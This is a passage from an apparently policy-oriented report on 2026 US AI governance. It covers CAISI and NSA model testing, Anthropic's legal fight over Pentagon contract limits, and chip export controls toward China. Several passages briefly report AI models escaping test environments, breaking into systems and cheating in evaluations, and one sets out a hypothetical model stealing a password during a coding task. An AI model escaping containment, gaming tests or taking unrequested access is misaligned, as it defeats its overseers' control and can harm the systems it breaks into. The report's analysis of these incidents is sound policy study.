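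On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that leading technology companies signed a separate accord. Trump had asked them for "tremendous self-policing", ABC News reports, but the administration has not explained how it will check that they keep their promises.

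### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after Trump signed the June order, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the story, the pause was supposed to last while the government implemented the order. Officials were also increasingly worried that people would misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

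The government has not given that reason publicly. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The explanation has also become less convincing, because the framework was ready in August, but ABC News was still reporting in November that the center had stopped publishing its research.

CAISI continued to publish some work after the reported halt. It assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and in July it issued *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with UK AISI on another Chinese model. NIST also lists more recent work, including advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring the uplift that models give their users.

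Public testing of leading American models seems to have disappeared. In 2024 the American and British institutes published joint results on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All the model assessments CAISI is known to have published since June 2026 concern Chinese models. CAISI had been moving in this direction before the halt. In November 2025, for example, it reported that China's Kimi K2 Thinking still lagged behind leading American models.

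Part of this pattern has an innocent explanation. Anyone can download these Chinese models and test them, so a government report reveals little that an attacker couldn't discover. A report on an unreleased American model is more sensitive, but that doesn't explain why the results should stay secret once the public is using the model.

Members of both parties objected to the halt. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise but wanted CAISI to resume publishing research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the commerce secretary to justify the halt and the departures of both directors. He also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese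 models, which Trump's own AI Action Plan required it to study.

Both men defended the center largely as a tool for competing with China. Khanna's letter presents loss of control as a defect of a Chinese product, citing a researcher's report that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. OpenAI had disclosed a similar escape by its own models three weeks before he wrote. Allies like these can help safety advocates defend a testing body, but they may not ask it to look for the same fault in American models.

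### Does a hacking test cover loss of control?

A cyber benchmark is relevant to loss of control because a model that can't break into computers will have trouble escaping from the one it runs on. Testing hacking ability can therefore show which models need the closest attention. If the NSA's threshold is sensible, it will probably cover many of the models that safety advocates worry about most.

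But the benchmark measures what a model can do when told to, and loss of control also depends on what the model does without being asked. Suppose two models get the same hacking score, but during a routine coding task, one reports that it lacks permission to open a file, while the other steals a password and opens it. Testers could tell them apart only by giving them ordinary work and watching for behaviour that nobody requested.

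The June order has the same gap. It tells the attorney general to prosecute people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, no criminal was directing them.

CAISI has done some work on unrequested behaviour, including a post about models that cheat in evaluations by breaking the rules to get a better score. Cheating in a test is a small matter, but a model that leaves its test environment to find the answers is doing something similar with worse consequences. The advice on incidents during training and testing is also relevant. American officials have addressed unrequested behaviour in blog posts and voluntary advice, while the one test that decides a model's official status is about hacking.

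Timing is another weakness. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to Trump, points out that only companies' own staff can use their best models. It estimates that in early 2026 these models were about two months ahead of public ones. A developer can ask the NSA about such a model, but the access period ends with a release, and a model kept inside the company may never be released. Safety advocates worry a good deal about these models because a company might use them to build the next generation before anyone outside has examined them.

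### The argument for secrecy

There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. If a benchmark's questions become public, developers can train models on the answers, and the scores no longer show what the models can do. The NSA may also want to test models against unrepaired software flaws, and publishing those would help criminals. A foreign spy could use a detailed ranking of unreleased models to choose which one to steal. Classified testing also lets the agency compare a model with what it knows about foreign hackers' methods, which a civilian institute could not do in public.

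These are good reasons for keeping test questions and unrepaired flaws secret, but weaker ones for withholding everything else. UK AISI published how often Mythos succeeded and how far it got in the network attack, and those figures would not help anyone repeat the attack. It has also publicly explained that it tests models with cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty and with simulated networks for longer attacks. The American government could similarly publish the dangers it tests for, the names of covered models after their release, and an overall result once companies have fixed the flaws.

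Open tests also let outsiders find things that officials missed. The researchers who reported Kimi K3's escape were apparently running an evaluation from the British institute. They were measuring the model's performance when they found a control problem. If the benchmark is classified, only people with a clearance can make such a discovery, and others will learn of it only if those people's superiors want them to.

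A few members of Congress can read classified results, so secret testing gets some outside scrutiny. But they can't quote the results in a public debate, and safety researchers can't check whether the tests were any good.

### Who is left to check the results

The government now has testing agreements with more companies than it had under Biden, and a process that might let it see a model before anyone else outside the developer. The NSA brings knowledge of real attacks that few safety organisations could match. These are considerable gains under an administration that came to office promising to remove rules on AI. It is unclear how much credit safety advocates deserve. They had argued for a government testing body for years, and one already existed to build on when Mythos appeared, but the hacking results seem to have persuaded officials more than any campaign did.

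The agencies' capacity is also uncertain. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. According to *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026), CISA was hiring again by November, with about 400 candidates in the pipeline. It still had no confirmed director.

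CAISI changed its name again in the autumn, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. Both could happen, and softened findings would be difficult to detect without published results.

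The June order contained one modest internal check, a requirement that the NSA director consult the national cyber director before deciding which models are covered. Sean Cairncross, who had helped impose the halt on CAISI's reports, left the cyber director post in November. His temporary replacement, Jay Clayton, is also Trump's AI czar and the director of national intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Clayton is due to stay until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies, who comes from the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department.

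## Whether an ally can refuse the military: Anthropic and the Pentagon

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. In early 2026 the Department of Defense insisted that Anthropic drop both exclusions. The company refused, and the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and military contractor. Unlike most safety advocates, Anthropic sells a product, but its dispute is the best evidence so far on whether a partner of the security agencies can keep its own limits.

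### From contract to blacklist

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of which neither side disputes. The Department had trusted Anthropic with sensitive work, giving it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signing an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

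Anthropic had also relaxed its usual rules for military customers, who could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. US forces later used Claude to help generate targets in Iran. So a partner can keep to two firm limits and still have its work used in ways many safety advocates would oppose.

Anthropic depended on the Department to keep its word on the limits. The company couldn't see what officials asked Claude to do, and it couldn't change or switch off a model it had handed over.

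In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of these restrictions but kept the two exclusions. In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, required an "any lawful use" clause in every Department contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Department, exchanged draft wording for three months. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude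 without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March.

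### Who should decide?

Hegseth's best argument is that, in a democracy, a contractor has no business forbidding a use that the law allows. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defence secretary, and Congress writes the laws that bind them both, whereas nobody elected Amodei.

Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when they need it. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that they could grant exceptions to the two exclusions, but the Department would have to call the company in real time to get one. The offer made the limits more flexible, but it sounded like a demand that the military ask permission in the middle of a battle. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei had told the Department that the company had no objection.

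In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a more moderate case for the Department. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he worries about the uncertainty the armed forces face when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a system they rely on.

Anthropic had a different argument for each exclusion. On weapons, Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He based this on the company's knowledge of how its models fail. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of neglecting this kind of judgement about whether a system is fit for its purpose.

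On surveillance, Anthropic argued that a promise to obey the law isn't enough, because AI can do things that existing law "was not written to address". For example, officials might lawfully hold millions of scattered records, too many for any staff to read, but a model could read them all and assemble a file on each person.

The weapons argument is the stronger one for a contractor, because it rests on the company's technical knowledge and would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough. Under the surveillance argument, a company would fill a gap in the law, which is normally the job of Congress, so Hegseth's objection is stronger there. But Anthropic wasn't stopping the Department from buying elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

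The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the exclusions would have limited it little in practice, and the fight was mainly over authority. The advocacy coalition framework predicts this pattern. Anthropic conceded most of its restrictions, and Hegseth was willing to call the remaining concerns understandable, but he would not give up the final decision.

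### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation separately. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the newer law sends such challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Defence procurement law of 2010 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
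| Other measures at issue | Trump's order to all agencies; Hegseth's ban on contractors | None |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the measures | 8 April: court refuses to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins most claims | 25 September: Anthropic loses, 2–1 |
| Latest step | Government's appeal against the March ruling, paused in April, still open in October | Anthropic's request for a rehearing, undecided in November |

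The 2010 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found no reason to think Anthropic would do that. Michael had first warned that the company might shut off Claude during an operation. The government dropped that claim after Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no access to models in use, and argued instead that a future version of Claude might contain hidden changes.

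The authorship and timing of the risk assessment also undermined the government's case. Michael wrote it himself, although regulations give that job to the under secretary for intelligence. He dated it one working day after Hegseth announced the result. Two days later he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. By the time she ruled, the government had conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

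Lin's order protects a company's right to say publicly why it refuses a use, but it does not require the military to respect the two exclusions. The Department may choose another supplier and may lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. Lin also rejected Anthropic's claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers.

The D.C. Circuit looked at many of the same events and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Department's view that relying on Claude was a national security risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the judges cited restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad.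 The majority found that the Department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation.

Lin had given little weight to one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit, arguing that a company that openly enforces its own restrictions is not a supply chain risk under the law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The disagreement matters to anyone considering working with the military because, if the majority is right, a partner that openly states its limits and keeps to them can be given the same label as a saboteur.

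The designation under the 2018 law still stands, so the Department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. Michael pointed to it after an earlier ruling against the government, writing that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*). Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on all business with contractors, which are both broader than the designation, remain blocked.

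On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

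### Who took sides

Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, from a database of lawsuits, lists outside briefs from a wide range of Anthropic's supporters. They included former service secretaries, retired officers and former national security officials, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, a group of Catholic theologians and several technology trade associations. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities. The Institute for Security and Technology, which surveyed security practitioners that year, filed one with Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary. The only outside brief for the government came from Thayer.

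These supporters could back Anthropic without sharing its view of autonomous weapons. The trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Like the opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws, the supporters were a short-term coalition with different reasons for wanting to stop the same measure.

The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety are not among the groups that filed briefs in the D.C. Circuit. They may have supported Anthropic but judged that their help would hurt it. Hegseth had already accused Anthropic of hiding behind "effective altruism", a charitable movement with close links to AI safety.

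No member of Congress appears on the list either, though Congress could settle the dispute by legislating limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The 2010 law requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they wouldn't work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that left this out, and according to Lin's order, Congress did not ask for more.

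### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon late on 27 February, hours after Trump and Hegseth had acted against Anthropic, according to *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026). Under the January strategy, any company that signs a new AI contract with the Department should expect the "any lawful use" clause.

OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer". In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater", but he runs OpenAI's main rival, which had just lost its own deal.

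A technical safeguard could in principle work better than Anthropic's contractual exclusions, because it might block a forbidden request, whereas Anthropic had no way to check whether officials obeyed the contract. But the D.C. Circuit majority counted Claude's refusals against Anthropic, so OpenAI could risk the same label if its safeguards blocked lawful requests. If they never did, they would be close to what Amodei alleged.

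One supplier's refusal can achieve little when the Department can turn to a competitor on the same day, as it did with OpenAI. If several leading companies had insisted on the same two exclusions, Hegseth would have had fewer alternatives, but he told Amodei that no other supplier had even raised the subject.

### What Anthropic had that a charity lacks

Anthropic could risk refusing mainly because officials wanted its product. In April, a month after the designation, Amodei discussed "opportunities for collaboration" on Anthropic's new Mythos model with senior White House officials. By then, according to news reports that Lin cited, Mythos was already in use at the NSA, which is part of the department that had declared the company a risk.

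A safety charity that tests models or advises an agency has nothing comparable to withhold. If it objects to a military use, the agency can hire someone else or do the testing itself.

The company could also absorb heavy losses, whereas a small organisation that depended on defence grants might close before the first hearing. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. But most of its customers were outside the military, and Claude overtook ChatGPT in app downloads for the first time after the Pentagon acted.

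A charity has one advantage in that it can keep its dependence low. If it takes no military money and holds no security clearance, an agency has less to threaten it with. But the charity also has less influence and gives up the access that made the alliance attractive.

### How far courts can protect an ally

Anthropic won in California partly because officials had acted so openly. Trump and Hegseth posted their anger on social media, and Michael's official memo cited the company's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. A more discreet secretary could have let the contract lapse without giving a reason. An unpaid adviser would be even easier to drop, since much of Lin's reasoning on fair process concerned Anthropic's right to compete for government work. The Atomic Energy Commission ended Oppenheimer's advisory role by revoking his clearance, and the government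 took 68 years to void that decision.

Courts are also most cautious about intervening when the military's need is most urgent. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to pause the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict". Anthropic won an order against the broader measures within a month, but nine months after the designation it still had not overturned the one that covers military work.

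Another ally might not be treated this harshly. Trump and Hegseth were unusually hostile, and Anthropic had already annoyed the administration by supporting AI regulation. Another secretary might simply have changed suppliers, without the threats or the label. Even then, the military could still have used another company's AI for the two purposes Anthropic excluded.

The Department had also worked under the same exclusions for more than a year, through a change of president, and objected only when its leaders adopted a new policy on contracts. Any partner whose limits depend on the current leadership's goodwill could face the same reversal. An advocate negotiating with an agency could at least ask for written terms on how either side may leave, because the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it risky to stay and keep refusing.

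## Whether the alliance speeds up the race with China

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, but it agrees with many China hawks that the United States should sell China fewer advanced AI chips. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan using equipment that only a few companies can make, so Washington and its allies can restrict the supply.

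China hawks want the limits in order to protect American power. Many safety advocates want them because a country with a comfortable lead has time to test its models properly. Opponents think the limits make both governments race harder. If the opponents are right, safety advocates helped cause a danger they were trying to prevent.

### How the rules changed

Part of the idea came from safety researchers interested in "compute governance", or controlling AI by controlling the hardware it runs on. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so they are easier to control than software, which anyone can copy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay opposing the controls, describes how an early interest in stopping anyone from misusing advanced AI narrowed to a focus on China in 2021 and 2022.

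In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both how fast they calculated and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which exchanged data more slowly but calculated just as fast. A year later officials dropped the limit on data exchange and relied mainly on "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was good for running models though poor for training them, and scored about 2,400 against a limit of 4,800.

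President Trump's administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025. In May it withdrew Biden's AI Diffusion Framework, which would have controlled exports of advanced chips worldwide. H20 sales resumed that summer, and by October Phenomenal World (2025) described the consensus for putting national security before sales as breaking down. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which scores about 15,800, more than six times the H20's score.

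The original proposals for compute governance would have covered American developers too. Biden's 2023 executive order took a small step towards this by requiring companies to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office but kept the chip limits that hawks wanted, though he later loosened them. The chip limits therefore outlasted the reporting rule, which had mattered mainly to safety advocates.

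### The bills in Congress

Since 2025 Congress has tried to put stricter limits into law, so that a president can't relax them so easily.

| Bill | What it would do | Who took sides | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chip companies serve American buyers before selling to China | For: Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Elizabeth Warren (Democrat), Microsoft, Amazon. Against: Nvidia, the White House | Left out of the 2025 defence bill |
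| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block other licences | For: Banks, Warren. Against: the Chinese government | Due to join the 2026 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | For: Warren. Against: the Chinese government | Due to join the 2026 defence bill |
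| Remote Access Security Act | Extend the controls to Chinese companies that use chips in foreign data centres over the internet | For: a large majority of the House | Passed the House in January 2026; AI Overwatch now has similar wording |

Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders have agreed to add AI Overwatch, Chip Security and a third bill, the MATCH Act, to the annual defence bill. MATCH would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not voted on this one by 4 December.

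Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last to give his approval. He first backed the measures publicly on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The same day he questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who admitted he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Scott said, "Profit will never come before patriotism" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

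Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, writes that Warren attacked Huang at the hearing for "putting America's national security at risk". Senate Democrats had also pressed Trump on AI export controls in September while he was meeting Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). From the right, Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accused Washington of "aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit".

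A safety advocate can support the same bills for a different reason. Rehman (2026), writing on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, complains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that some of the bill's deadlines are "longer than my AI timelines". The March version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require tracking. It also let the department choose "periodic" audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that smugglers could move chips before an expected visit. Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for this reason.

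The coalition is short-term, and its members disagree about what should happen next. Scott and Banks want America to stay ahead, while safety advocates want it to use some of that lead to slow down.

### Would a lead buy time?

Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted AI secrets guarded because developers with a long lead have time to stop and fix a dangerous model. Chip limits are also supposed to lengthen the lead, by slowing Chinese developers. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that even a few months' lead could matter a great deal if AI progress speeds up.

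Supporters of the controls can cite the head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. At a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted him as saying that his company had never lacked money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. He may have been partly excusing his company's results, but it would be odd for him to complain about the ban if the controls had no effect.

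The opposing argument is that the controls frighten China into taking steps it would otherwise have put off. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tighter American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly around Taiwan. China has already restricted exports of rare earths, metals that electronics and car makers need. The Cairo Review essay warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI using Taiwanese chips. The essay also argues that no global safety regime can work without China, and that the controls make Chinese participation much harder to get.

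The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to make their own chips. According to Phenomenal World, they were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. But Beijing had wanted self-sufficiency in chips for years before 2022, and it has sometimes discouraged its own companies from buying the Nvidia chips they were allowed to have. Unlimited American sales might have slowed China's effort to make its own chips, but probably wouldn't have ended it.

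Critics sometimes argue that the controls have failed and also that they are pushing China towards war. Both claims could be true, because a policy can look hostile without working. But if Chinese companies can keep up without American chips, Beijing has less reason to take risks over Taiwan to get them.

China objects to the new bills, and in July it denounced the plan to put them in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This protest doesn't show whether China would refuse to discuss AI safety because of the bills.

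### How far ahead is the United States?

The United States seems to have much more computing power than China. In the research group Epoch AI's database of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75% of the total performance in 2025 and China had about 15%. But the database covered only a minority of the world's AI computing, and smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad make the true gap harder to estimate.

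The gap between the models is smaller. *The Great AI Game*, published in July 2026 by the Austrian research institute oiip, found that freely downloadable models consistently catch up with the best ones within months. Many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese. Developers catch up partly by copying what leading companies have already done, which takes much less computing power than doing it first. A country can therefore stay a few months behind without being able to take the lead.

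For safety advocates, a lead of some months is useful if someone uses it to slow development. Dario Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would fit within a six-month lead. But when he and other executives called for slower development in September, Trump refused. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes the refusal to Trump's view of AI leadership as a contest with China.

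So far, the chip limits may have gained time, but the government has shown little interest in using it for safety. Supporters can reply that a later president might use it that way, and that by then it will be too late to create a lead.

### How companies used the race

*When the Chips are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, examines how technology companies used the idea of a race with China from 2017 to 2025. One of its authors drew on that research for Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Transformer's main funder also supported two of the think tanks the article describes as influential, so the article is partly criticism from inside the AI safety world.

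The idea of an AI race with China became popular in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

Companies soon began citing the race with China as a reason to limit regulation and increase defence spending. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that restricting technology such as facial recognition could leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, would "let China take the lead on AI". Military suppliers such as Palantir and Scale AI made the argument for defence spending. The Pentagon's request for AI funding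 rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

By 2025, companies and officials were using the race with China to justify opposite policies. Anthropic cited it in asking for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia claimed that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, preferred having Chinese AI run on American chips to pushing China into building its own. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the AI Action Plan, including in an argument for looser copyright rules.

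AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* similarly found that companies and security officials used the rivalry to resist competition and privacy rules. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks (2025) think that securitization largely drives talk of this rivalry, because officials see AI's military uses as vital to national security.

This shows that companies used the argument, but it is harder to prove that it worked. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost and ignored how people used them. A speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* doubted that competition with China motivates most American policy, though he agreed that some people on both sides see everything as a race.

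Transformer also questions whether China is racing towards AGI. China's main AI plan focuses on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state AGI project would need to. However, the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba do want to build AGI. A hawk can also worry about Chinese drones or hackers without believing in an AGI race.

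### Did fear of China delay the May order?

On 21 May 2026, Trump postponed his executive order on AI testing and told reporters that he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026).

But Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) described the reason as "not entirely clear". Some of its anonymous sources said that several technology executives invited to the signing ceremony couldn't come, and the president may well have preferred to talk about China rather than their absence. Sacks's reported opposition to the draft may also have played a part.

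The delay lasted only twelve days, and *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order Trump then signed as a major change from his earlier hands-off approach. If worry about China also explains why the final order shortened the government's testing period, that worry set safety advocates back much more than the delay did.

### Did safety researchers inflame fears of China?

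People in the AI safety movement disagree about whether the movement has helped speed up the race with China. The accusation that it has starts with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, was a major funder, and CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. According to Transformer, Matheny and his former CSET colleagues Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan later worked in the White House, and WIRED traced much of the work on the 2022 controls to this group.

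Defenders of CSET reply that its early research often eased fears by showing that Chinese AI was less advanced than Washington believed. In 2023 CSET's Helen Toner and two co-authors argued in *Foreign Affairs* that regulating American AI would not give China the lead. Safety advocates needed someone to make that argument because their opponents were citing competition with China against every bill.

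Some researchers favored both competing with China and cooperating with it. Saif Khan of CSET told senators in 2021 that democracies should control chip exports to stay ahead, but he also recommended working with China to avoid a race to the bottom. He joined the White House soon afterwards. The government adopted strict controls, while official talks with China on AI did not begin until 2024.

The researchers probably influenced the design and timing of the controls more than the hostility toward China behind them. Trump had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from many American chips during his first term, and a national commission led by Eric Schmidt was recommending that America stay two generations ahead in chipmaking. Washington also selects for hawks, because someone who believes that AI will be enormously powerful but sees no urgency about China will struggle to get a hearing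 there. Safety-minded people who stay may become more hawkish, or those who disagree may leave.

Some people think that AI controlled by the Chinese government would be almost as bad as AI that nobody controls, and they will accept some extra risk of an accident to prevent Chinese control. Others think that even an authoritarian government wants its people to live, so a race isn't worth the risk if there is a modest chance that advanced AI is hard to control. Amodei warned in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", according to the Cairo Review. He now favours both chip limits and a slower pace at home.

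### Cooperation that continued anyway

Chip controls have not ended cooperation with China. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety research, China became the Americans' most frequent foreign partner in 2017 and still was in 2022, the last year of the data.

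Governments have done much less. American and Chinese officials held a formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both came after the 2022 export controls, so the controls did not rule out diplomacy, though diplomats might have achieved more without the controls. China also contributed to the international scientific report on AI safety. In 2026 the two governments were considering new official talks, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead.

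In February 2025, China gained a counterpart to the British and American testing institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing organisations centred on Tsinghua University. It represents China abroad and doesn't test models itself, although several of its members do. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist, and Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. Some of its experts seem genuinely worried about catastrophe, but Singer and colleagues think the government supports the association mainly because it wants a place in international discussions.

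### What is safe to share?

The United States helped make Soviet nuclear weapons safer in the early 1960s by sharing the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American bombs worked. RAND notes that American officials later refused to share the locks with Pakistan, partly because they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if they were better protected.

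AI safety raises a worse version of the same problem, because many safety techniques also make models more useful. A method that trains a model to follow human preferences can also train it to follow the Communist Party's. Developers can use a test of hacking skill to train a model to hack. RAND's commentary therefore favors avoiding technical work and instead discussing risk management, red lines and incident reporting. Americans might learn something from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's existing AI regulations require it.

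Bucknall and colleagues, who include researchers from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment, are more open to technical cooperation. They compare four areas:

| Area | Example | Main worry | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
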